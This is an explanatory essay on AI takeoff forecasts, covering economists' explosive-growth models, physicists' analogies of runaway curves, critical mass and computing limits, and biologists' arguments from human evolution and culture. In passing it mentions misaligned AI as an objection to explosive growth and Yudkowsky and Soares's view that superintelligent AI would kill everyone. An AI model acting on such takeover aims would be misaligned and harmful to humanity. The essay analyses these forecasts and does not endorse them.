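The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, they help on balance, as microscopes helped biologists. If φ is negative, better tools don't fully make up for the remaining ideas being harder to find. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel out.

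If the number of researchers stays fixed, p is simply φ. Growth then slows down whenever φ is below 1, and it takes a growing number of researchers to keep it steady. But suppose AI systems do the research, and research effort grows in proportion to technology. For example, software that is twice as efficient might let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then R = c·A, where c is another constant, and the equation becomes:

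dA/dt = θ·(c·A)^λ·A^φ = (θ·c^λ)·A^(λ + φ)

This is the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^p with p = λ + φ. Growth runs away if p is greater than 1. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, p is 1.25 and each doubling of technology takes 16% less time than the last. If φ is 0 instead, p is 0.75 and each doubling takes 19% longer. So the argument doesn't require research to get easier. At λ = 1, any φ above zero is enough for growth to run away.

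Kremer's own estimates, based on the long history of population and modern growth rates, are 1.2 for λ and 0.4 for φ, which would put p at 1.6. But he derived them from human societies and assumed that modern growth had reached a steady state, so they are weak evidence about machines.

### How much machines have to do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model what happens as machines take over different parts of the economy. If machines produce all goods while technology keeps improving steadily, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, income can become infinite in finite time. Their version of the equation sets λ at 1, so this happens whenever φ is positive.

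Whether partial automation is enough for an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is exactly 1, automating half the tasks in production and half in research might be enough, given a φ of 0.5 and a strong enough effect of technology on output. In notes on a later copy, Jones marks the last step of the published proof as wrong. The economist Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro has since produced another, which Jones calls elegant.

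But an elasticity of 1 fits history badly. It implies that growth and capital owners' share of income should both have risen as automation spread, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. With an elasticity below 1, which Aghion and colleagues consider the natural case, researchers remain essential until machines can do every research task. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year then leads to steady growth, even when those tasks are in research.

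Full automation might not be enough to cause an explosion either. Ideas could run out as fish do, and Aghion and colleagues write that a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond". A different problem is that people must learn more and more before they can add anything new. AI could help with this because a machine can absorb much more existing knowledge. Progress could also depend on tasks that natural laws make hard to improve, such as generating electricity, where efficiency gains have been modest.

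Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek reviewed a wider range of growth models in 2020. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the models' outcomes range from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time, depending on how well capital can replace labor, how many tasks machines take over, and how much AI improves research. The review shows that standard economic models permit an explosion, but it leaves open how likely the necessary conditions are.

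### Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate the probability of an explosion. They begin with a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how hard it has become to find new ideas. In the notation used here, Bloom's team estimates λ/(1 − φ) at about 0.32 for the US economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to improve technology by 1% a year. Because this ratio is below 1, λ + φ is too, and growth wouldn't explode if research effort grew only as fast as technology.

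But growth can accelerate in an economy that can build its own workers. Suppose output rises by 1% and pays for 1% more digital workers, machines and research. If doubling all workers and machines doubles production, the additional ones raise output by a further 1%, and the research eventually adds about 0.32%. The first 1% increase therefore leads to a larger one of 1.32%, and growth accelerates. Today the economy can't build workers, and capital accounts for only about 30% of production. A 1% increase in output then leads to a further increase of only 0.62% (0.30% from capital and 0.32% from research), so growth fades unless the population grows.

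The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* dismisses such results as a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions, because growth eventually slows if returns to capital fall even slightly below constant. Growth does slow in that case if technology stands still. But with Bloom's estimate, growth still accelerates as long as 1% more workers and machines raise output by more than 0.68%, well below the 1% that constant returns would give.

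Explosive growth might not require new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a digital worker would need about $15,000 worth of computing, if software can match the human brain and the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year just by making more digital workers and machines. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also plausible, the same formula implies that the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. Cheaper chips would reduce the investment needed, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected chip prices to halve about every two and a half years.

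They then rate nine objections by the chance that each would prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Main reply | Chance of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Enormous gains give countries reasons to lift or evade restrictions | 10–33% |
| Scarce land, energy or equipment | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land almost 70-fold | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | The last tasks are the most valuable, so growth would surge late | 10–33% |
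| Unreliable or misaligned AI | Humans would probably have to keep only a limited share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics that miss the growth | Past errors in GDP were mostly small and unbiased | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | Adding digital workers could be enough | 1–10% |
| A preference for human services | Output could still rise at least eightfold | 1–10% |
| No acceleration from earlier inventions | None of them could replace labor in general | 1–10% |
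| Physical limits | They are still very far away | 1–10% |

If these objections were independent, the chance that none succeeded would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections overlap, because if intelligence can get around one bottleneck, it can probably get around others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, provided that AI able to do most or all jobs arrives this century. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. The ranges come from judgements on a verbal scale, not from the model. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson had tentatively put the chance at 30% under a similar condition.

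### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

*The Great Inflection?* (June 2023) is a debate between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Besiroglu. Both assumed that AI could do most or all of what people do, and asked whether growth would then be at least ten times faster for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy 10% to 20%. Clancy pointed out that an economy growing 20% a year would fit 90 years of ordinary progress into ten, about as much progress as separates covered wagons from rockets.

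Clancy's main argument is that many small obstacles would add up. Crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and engineers learn from a rocket only after they have built and launched it. Besiroglu answered that a much richer economy could launch tens or hundreds of rockets at once instead of waiting a year between designs. Launching so many would waste money, but money wouldn't be the main constraint. AI could also plan more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. This answer is good for rockets but weaker for a drug whose side effects appear after ten years. Clancy thought the replies were mostly speculative, and that explosive growth needed too many of them to be right.

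They also disagreed about regulation. Clancy listed building permits, clinical trials and professional licenses as obstacles, and expected democracies to update their rules slowly. Besiroglu agreed that regulation had held back nuclear power, but noted that the cost of training a given AI model was falling by about 60% a year, so enforcing a ban would soon require enormous surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers took people, machines and blueprints abroad anyway. The example shows how hard it is to contain a technology, but it is weak evidence about rules on domestic use, since a hospital couldn't replace all its doctors in secret.

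Besiroglu wanted critics who cite scarce materials to name a resource that the economy needs, that has no substitute even with much better technology, and whose supply can't grow tenfold. Clancy had mentioned rare earth metals, but replied that the argument didn't depend on any single resource, because one industry might lack materials, another data and another time. Industries without such shortages could improve explosively but, through Baumol's cost disease, end up as a small part of GDP.

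Besiroglu also pointed out that the agricultural and industrial revolutions sped up growth by about as much as the forecast requires. The evidence is much better for recent centuries than for the distant past. Hanson's series has only two population estimates from before 10,000 B.C.: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 B.C. Economic output for those periods is inferred from population. The economist Brad DeLong, who compiled most of the series, warned in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that his figures' rough agreement with other estimates doesn't make them correct.

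Different curves also fit the same history. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that growth may have accelerated continuously, as in Kremer's model, or switched to new modes, as in Hanson's. Hanson's model fits the data with an average error of under 2%, against 10% for the best continuously accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model also has more adjustable parameters. When Hanson refitted it using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. The model also implies that the economy is now speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but the doubling time has lengthened from about 15 years to about 25. History is therefore a good reason not to dismiss another acceleration, but it doesn't reliably show when one would happen or how fast it would be.

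Clancy's last objection was to using growth models so far outside the conditions they describe. A simplification that is harmless at 2% growth might matter a great deal at 20%. He added that if reasoning can't reliably predict a transformed economy, then perhaps intelligence is also less powerful than AI optimists believe. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine that is bad at forecasting could still design a better factory. By the end, Besiroglu thought any probability between 25% and 75% was defensible.

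### What the economists disagree about

Both camps mostly accept that growth can explode once machines do every essential task, so they differ mainly over how soon that will happen. Jones and Tonetti's cautious scenario extends the past rate of automation, while Besiroglu expects automation to speed up. Engineers had to design each earlier machine for a particular job, but adding computing power to the training of an AI model can improve it at many jobs at once. He therefore expects that AI developers will have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after they have enough for the first 20%.

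They also disagree about what output can buy. If AI can replace workers in general, including researchers, money can buy more labor and more ideas, but it buys much less if weak links remain. Bloom's estimate is low enough that research alone wouldn't cause an explosion, so the forecast depends on whether machines can also expand the rest of the economy, including construction, mining and machine manufacturing.

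## Physicists: runaway curves, critical mass and physical limits

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* (1960) found an exponent of about 2 in the history of human population before Kremer did. It fitted nearly the same equation to the same kind of data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Forecasters apply four ideas from physics to AI. Physicists have done much of the work on two of them, runaway curves and the physical limits of computation. The third, critical mass, appeals mostly to AI theorists, and people from many fields talk loosely about the fourth, phase transitions.

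### The population curve that reached infinity

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. In most species, they wrote, crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster in percentage terms. If the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is population, then:

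dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got the best fit with k = 0.990. The returns exponent p is therefore about 2.01, and the solution is:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. To stay on the curve, it would have had to be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

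The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, and the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday. It is less clear how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. MacEachern (2026) writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek argument that humanity should control its numbers before nature did. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat" to keep population constant, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

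The formula worked well for three decades. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) dates the start of its failure to around 1993. For mid-2023, the formula predicted about 54 billion people, while the World Bank counted 8.06 billion.

But the growth rate began to fall long before the totals showed it. In 1960 the formula implied growth of about 1.5% a year, and the real rate in that decade was about 2%, so population ran ahead of the curve. It was still ahead in 1987, when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, even though the growth rate had been falling for about 20 years.

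Demographers objected at once that population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop, according to a *Science* news report that appears in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). That limit means the equation must fail eventually, but it failed decades before pregnancy could have been the constraint. It failed because richer families had fewer children, which is also what ended the acceleration in Kremer's model. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is roughly the cut von Foerster had asked for, and it fell mostly without a peoplo-stat.

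The equation couldn't have predicted this, because population is its only variable. It describes the loop from people to ideas to output and back as a whole, so it can't show whether any one link is weakening. A curve fitted to a single measure of AI progress has the same defect. An AI takeoff would require money to keep turning into chips, electricity and useful research, and forecasters can find out whether it will only by studying those links directly.

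### Later fits to the same curve

Physicists have continued to fit the population data. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plots 1/N instead of the population N, a method physicists often use for phase transitions. If N grows hyperbolically toward infinity, 1/N falls to zero in a straight line. The points lie close to such a line from about 1800 to 2000, and the line reaches zero in 2030. But the points bend away from the line after 2000, and Yakovenko expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030.

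Yakovenko also found that the data before 1700 follow a slower curve, which would reach infinity in the year 3130. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, but Yakovenko's fit implies that she would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. The faster curve fits only about three centuries of data, after the Industrial Revolution changed the rate of growth, and not the two millennia it had seemed to fit.

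Other fits give different dates. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, a paper by Johansen and Sornette, fitted both population and economic output and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko notes that Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the population data, and that all three gave exponents close to that of a simple hyperbola. Since dates 20 years apart suit the data about equally well, the fit isn't much use for predicting when the singularity would occur.

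### Lists of milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a more ambitious version of the argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One of Kurzweil's graphs plots major events in the history of the universe, life and technology, and shows the gaps between them shrinking. Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed the list behind one of these graphs. Theodore Modis, who trained as a physicist, had compiled its 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Korotayev took the rate of change at each milestone to be 1 divided by the years until the next one. The best fit was:

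rate = 2.05 / (2029 − year)

Korotayev then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and got a formula with 1.89 in place of 2.05 and a singularity in 2027. Both formulas explained about 99.9% of the variation. Modis and Panov had worked independently and had used no common sources, so Korotayev concluded that the acceleration follows a real law.

One objection is that people choose the milestones, and Modis and Panov chose differently. Modis includes the first orangutan, which Panov leaves out. Modis also combines democracy, city states, the Greeks and Buddha into one milestone, and dates the extinction of the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago, while Panov dates it to 66 million. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev thinks these differences make the agreement between the curves more impressive.

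But two quite different lists can agree simply because each event on them is about half as old as the one before. If a list has events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, the gaps are 500, 250 and 125 years, and the rate of change at each event is exactly 2 divided by its age. That rate reaches infinity on the day the list was written. Korotayev's two constants, 2.05 and 1.89, are very close to 2, so his result amounts to finding that Modis and Panov each chose events roughly half as old as the one before. People know more about recent events and tend to divide them more finely, so a careful historian in 1800 might have produced the same curve with a singularity soon after 1800.

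Change may still have accelerated. Population and economic output both did, and nobody selected those figures to fit a pattern. But the milestones add little to that evidence and can't date a takeoff. Korotayev reads the date as a turning point after which change will slow down, so he doesn't expect infinite change either.

Some physicists apply the population curve to AI. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find that the hyperbola fits from about 1680 to 1966, after which growth slows in a pattern they call "reversed criticality". They suggest that the human population, as the only known case of growing intelligence, can serve as a model for AI, and that AI will also avoid its singularity. The analogy leaves out that population growth slowed because people decided to have fewer children. Companies that get richer from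 AI have no obvious reason to build less of it.

### Critical mass

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, m, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. After n generations, the number of splits per generation is m^n times what it was at the start. Over 1,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size if m is 0.99, and grows to about 21,000 times its original size if m is 1.01. Critical mass is the amount of material at which m reaches 1.

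Alan Turing, a mathematician, compared minds to atomic piles in 1950 and wondered whether a machine could be made "super-critical", so that one idea put into it would lead to many more. Yudkowsky has used the comparison for years. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an If Anyone Builds It supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains why the comparison appeals to people who expect a sudden takeoff. Adding a little more uranium to a pile can raise the average number of further fissions each fission causes from just below 1 to just above it. The result changes completely, even though nothing special happens to the neutrons at that threshold. Smooth progress in AI therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth outcome. Progress depends on human researchers if each improvement in an AI leads to slightly less than one further improvement, but sustains itself if each leads to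 slightly more than one.

That is a sound argument that a threshold could exist. The speed of growth above it depends on the length of a generation. At m = 1.01, a reaction needs about 70 generations to double. In a bomb, where a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, that takes less than a millionth of a second. If a generation of AI improvement took a month, doubling would take almost six years.

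A chain reaction with a constant m also grows only exponentially. In the growth equation, p is 1, and the constant a is negative when m is below the threshold and positive when m is above it. An intelligence explosion requires each round to make the next one faster, so either m must rise as the AI improves or the rounds must get shorter. Yudkowsky has a reason to expect this, since a better AI may also be better at finding improvements. But the bomb isn't evidence for it, because m falls during the explosion as the fuel expands and more neutrons escape. The Hiroshima bomb blew itself apart after splitting less than 2% of its uranium.

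Physicists can also predict when a pile will become critical. Below the threshold, a pile multiplies neutrons from outside by 1/(1 − m), which is 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added layers and worked out in advance which layer would make the pile critical. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody knows how close AI is to its thresholds. If the threshold works like a pile's, however, there should be a warning, because each contribution from human researchers will lead to more and more progress as m approaches 1. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a different kind of threshold, where several abilities must all be good enough before the system works. In that case, the last ability could arrive with much less warning.

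Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for AI Impacts, clears up a common confusion about the critical-mass analogy. People who half remember the argument may think it predicts a jump in AI like the one nuclear weapons brought in explosive power, which was one of the most abrupt in the history of technology. Until 1940, no explosive was even twice as powerful as TNT. Five years later the best one was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful.

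The critical-mass analogy describes how one pile behaves as people add material to it. It doesn't show whether the first powerful AI will be far better than earlier machines, because the jump in weapons had a different cause. Older explosives also used chain reactions, but chemical ones. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy, and nothing in nature falls in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Critical mass can't explain the lack of intermediate weapons, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938, and even gradual improvement from then until 1945 would have packed about a thousand years of ordinary progress into less than seven.

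Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their main argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on one. They treat the possibility of a threshold mostly as a reason to act early.

### What a phase transition would require

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's large-scale behaviour when some quantity passes a threshold. Water freezes at 0°C, and iron loses its permanent magnetism at about 770°C. Panov also applies the term to milestones in history, but uses it to mean little more than "a big change".

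Physicists use "phase transition" to mean something they can measure. They need a quantity to vary, such as temperature, and an order parameter, which describes the state of the whole system. In iron, the order parameter is the magnetization, which is zero above a threshold temperature and nonzero below it. In a continuous transition like this one, the regions in which atoms act together grow without limit as the temperature approaches the threshold. Other properties follow power laws, varying as a fixed power of the distance from the threshold. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues explain that the exponents depend only on a few general features of the system, so very different materials can share them.

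The term "phase transition" could apply literally to AI if researchers gradually increased some quantity, such as the computing power used in training, and found a threshold at which a well-chosen measure of the AI's behaviour changed in kind. The change should also get sharper in larger systems, because only an infinitely large system can have a perfectly sharp transition. If the transition were continuous, differently built models should have the same critical exponents near the threshold. A sudden rise on one test wouldn't be enough evidence, since it might only reflect how the test awards points.

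It is reasonable to look for sudden transitions in a neural network. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Roberts compares such a network to the air in a room. Nobody can follow every molecule, but simple laws of pressure and temperature emerge from their collective behavior, and physicists can describe large networks in a similar way. In 1990 the physicist Géza Györgyi calculated that an idealized network whose connections can take only two values jumps to perfect accuracy once it has seen about 1.25 examples per connection.

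A literal phase transition in a network would be a change in one system as somebody varies its size or training. Takeoff also depends on laboratories, chip factories and money, so the transition alone wouldn't amount to one. An abrupt transition can also take a long time. Ice melts at a precise temperature, but melting it takes as much heat as warming the same water from 0°C to 80°C, so a frozen lake can take weeks to thaw. An AI ability that appeared at a precise amount of computing power would still arrive only as fast as people could build the computers.

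Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues propose that human society had its own critical point in 2026. They compare the growing regions in a material to human groups, which grew from families and tribes to a global network. The comparison is suggestive, but they don't measure the size of those regions in any society. Their main evidence is the shape of the population curve, which a simple feedback between people and ideas also produces without any phase transition.

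### Black holes, heat and the cost of computers

Physicists usually write about limits to argue against runaway forecasts. Roberts, who has also worked as an AI researcher and investor, begins with the fact that every AI runs on physical machines. Machines have mass, and enough mass in one place collapses into a black hole.

An object becomes a black hole when its radius is smaller than 2GM/c², where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. If you keep stacking identical servers, the mass grows in proportion to their number but the radius grows only as the cube root, so the pile must eventually collapse. Roberts uses a server that has eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), weighs 130 kg and occupies 0.15 cubic metres, and finds that the collapse happens at roughly 10^37 GPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10^4. The collapsing computer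 would weigh more than 100 million suns, and its radius would be almost three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Roberts admits that nobody expects to build it. The example shows that computation has a limit, though more ordinary limits are much closer.

One limit is money. Around 2023, when the best training computers cost about $100 million, Roberts estimated that companies could afford two or three more generations, each costing ten times as much as the last, and that the whole world could afford about five. Electricity is another limit, since a million of these servers, with 8 million GPUs, would use at least as much power as New York City at its summer peak. Roberts also cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink only by another factor of four before heat starts to cause errors. Signals also take longer to cross larger computers. Light takes 3.3 millionths of a second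 to travel a kilometre, and a modern GPU goes through thousands of cycles in that time.

Physics also limits how little energy computing can use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. Roberts's servers use about 10 kilowatts for eight GPUs, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second, so one operation takes roughly 10^-12 joules. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, chips could become about 400,000 times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient.

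These distances are easier to compare if you ask how long they would last at one doubling a year:

| Ceiling | Room left, from about 2023 | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending a year's world output on one computer | 1 million times | 20 years |
| Landauer's limit for ordinary chips | about 400,000 times | 19 years |
| Turning the whole Earth into GPUs | 4 × 10^19 times | 65 years |
| Collapse into a black hole | 10^33 times | 110 years |

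Two of these ceilings are close enough to matter within a few decades, and a runaway takeoff, where each doubling takes less time than the last, would reach them sooner. But they would mostly determine where a takeoff ends. Spending on computers could grow a million-fold and chips could become hundreds of thousands of times more efficient before either limit applies, which leaves room for an enormous change. Better software could also get more out of the same hardware.

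The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the power that New York uses on a hot day could supply 500 million brains. The brain shows that physics permits human-level intelligence on far less power than today's data centers use, but that doesn't mean engineers will soon know how to build it.

Roberts similarly concludes that the physical limits matter to people who imagine an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to those who see AI as a new technology, even an extremely transformative one. The practical limits deserve more attention than Roberts's title suggests, because power stations and chip factories take years to build, and a takeoff that needed many more of them would be delayed.

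### Modis and the S-curve

A ceiling can also show up in the data before anyone knows what causes it. In 2002 Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to milestones in the growth of complexity and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would now decline. Kurzweil used Modis's milestones to argue for the opposite conclusion, a singularity.

Modis used hand-picked milestones, so this forecast is no more reliable than Kurzweil's. But the general point is good. Fruit flies in a bottle and bacteria in a dish follow S-curves, and for a while their growth looks unstoppable.

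An S-curve assumes a fixed ceiling, and it is hard to know whether AI has one. People have repeatedly raised the ceiling on their own population by inventing better ways to grow food. Yakovenko found that the human population grew faster than exponentially for thousands of years, contrary to the S-curve that biologists would have expected. If researchers keep finding new methods as the old ones run out, AI could pass through several S-curves while its overall progress stayed exponential or even accelerated.

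The early part of an S-curve also looks much like an exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, for example from 100% a year to 90%. To detect that slowdown, forecasters would have to measure the growth rate of AI capability with an error of less than a tenth, on a scale that stayed the same from year to year. But researchers keep having to replace their tests because models come to score too high for the tests to measure further progress.

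## Biologists: human evolution, culture and selection

Forecasters take growth curves from biology, and also a comparison between people and chimpanzees. A human brain is similar in plan to a chimpanzee's but three to four times as large, with about 86 billion neurons to the chimpanzee's 28 billion. People have built cities and gone to the Moon, and no other ape has come close. If a larger brain and a few other changes made that much difference, a modest change to an AI might also make it vastly more powerful.

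Most people who use or dispute this comparison aren't biologists. Yudkowsky and Christiano work on AI, as does Quintin Pope, one of the comparison's main critics. Anson Ho, who wrote a long survey of the arguments, trained in experimental physics. Evolutionary biologists and anthropologists have said much less about takeoff, and those who have discussed it are cautious about its speed.

### The argument from chimpanzees

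Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor several million years ago, which is recent on the scale of animal evolution. Yudkowsky has argued since his 2008 debate with Hanson that such a large gap in power between the two species, opening in such a short time, suggests a threshold in intelligence itself.

This conclusion assumes that intelligence, rather than something else about people, caused the gap, and that the gap opened abruptly compared with earlier progress. It also assumes that selection had favoured intelligence for a long time beforehand, because otherwise the jump might only show that selection had changed direction. Finally, it assumes that AI ability depends on design and computing power roughly as animal ability depends on brains.

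Brain size alone can't be the explanation, since an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. A small improvement in design may also have been necessary, but that would hardly weaken the argument, because AI researchers constantly look for such improvements. They can also triple a model's computing power far faster than evolution tripled brain size.

### What evolution selected for

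Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture. These abilities matter very little to a chimpanzee's survival, so it wouldn't be surprising if simple changes could make an ape much better at them. Selection doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even if their group eventually gains a great deal.

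Traits that evolution selects for tend to change gradually, but other traits can change abruptly. Unlike evolution, AI developers consistently select for usefulness, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to improve much more smoothly.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a physics student who learns abstract algebra only when a problem in relativity requires it. Years of physics make the algebra easy to learn. The student's skill at algebra would jump suddenly, while their skill at physics would improve steadily. If the student had studied algebra from the beginning, that skill would have improved steadily too.

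Yudkowsky accepts that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, but thinks the human case is still evidence about how minds work. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time. It shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet those brains could also design nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes to a mind's design must greatly increase what it can do. In reply, Christiano explains why evolution might have missed a smoother path, but he doesn't prove that one exists.

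Yudkowsky grants that today's training methods might follow a smoother path than evolution did. Neural networks learn shallow patterns across a wide range of subjects, which makes them useful for many things before they understand any of them deeply. But he thinks researchers could still come across a deeper, more general kind of ability before the shallow kind has transformed the economy.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that Christiano's reply works only if simple changes could have made animals much better at culture, and if AI developers will keep finding the simple changes that make AI much more useful. Ngo gives the first a 50% chance and the second 30%. Multiplying these would give the reply a 15% chance of working, but Ngo thinks the two questions are too closely connected to multiply their probabilities. Writing the essay moved Ngo only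 slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Developers can overlook useful ideas. Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits. How much such an oversight matters depends on how ideas combine with computing power. Suppose an idea is worth 10 extra units of computing. It doubles what a 10-unit system can do but adds only 1% to a 1,000-unit system, so the jump shrinks as computing power grows. If the idea doubles the value of all computing, finding it once systems have 1,000 units adds the equivalent of another 1,000 at once. Ngo suspects that AI has moved from the first situation towards the second.

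There is also reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow smoothly even if its ability doesn't. A wild animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, but people can fill in for whatever an AI can't do, so an AI can earn money by doing half of a job long before it can do all of it. This supports Christiano's view for as long as people and AI work together, but it has little bearing on an AI that suddenly no longer needs the help.

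### Copying and the start of culture

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for around 97% of that time, until farming began about 10,000 years ago. If a better brain had been enough to produce today's gap in power between humans and other animals, the gap should have opened much earlier.

Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist who studies human evolution, thinks people owe their success mainly to culture. He told Harvard Magazine (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he said that human brains have been shrinking for the last 10,000 years, the same period in which human power has grown fastest. One possible explanation for the shrinking is specialization, since people who can rely on one another's knowledge don't each need as large a brain.

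Experiments comparing infants with apes fit this account. Human infants and chimpanzees do about equally well on tests of working memory and simple physics, but the infants are much better at learning from others.

Culture could still have started abruptly. Ngo cites work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of nine learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 19, and at 99% through 99. A small gain in accuracy therefore makes culture last much longer.

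This could create a threshold. If each generation's discoveries add 6% to the stock of skills it inherited, the total shrinks by 1% when the generation preserves 93% of the old skills and grows by 1% when it preserves 95%. In the growth equation, the returns exponent p is 1 in both cases and only the sign of the constant a changes, much as it does when a pile of uranium reaches critical mass.

But just above the threshold, doubling the stock of skills takes about 70 generations, or around 1,700 years. So crossing a threshold in copying accuracy wouldn't be enough for a fast takeoff. It is also easier to copy how someone catches a fish than how they build a house. If each skill starts to spread at a different level of accuracy, culture as a whole could grow gradually.

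Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture and estimates the probability that each is the main reason. Culture may not be very useful until a species is already clever and sociable (40%). Evolution may not have selected for it directly (45%), perhaps because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and speakers can lie. Or culture may be too complex to evolve without other abilities (15%). Christiano's reply fits best with the second explanation. The other two make a jump in AI more plausible, because an AI that already had the supporting abilities might gain an important new one very quickly.

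### Pope's case that AI already has this advantage

Pope thinks the human jump had a particular cause that AI development doesn't share. In Pope's account, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, except what its genes carry forward. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection acts once. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes. Brains could then improve gradually and still produce an explosion once people could pass on what they knew.

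AI developers don't have a similar waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of millions of short-lived ones. Each new model usually starts from scratch, but this wastes little. If each training run uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier runs combined used only 11% as much as the new one.

Language models also start with a culture to learn from, the internet, so each improvement in their ability to learn from text is useful immediately. Early humans gained little from getting better at learning from culture until there was enough of it to learn, and little culture could accumulate until they got better at learning it.

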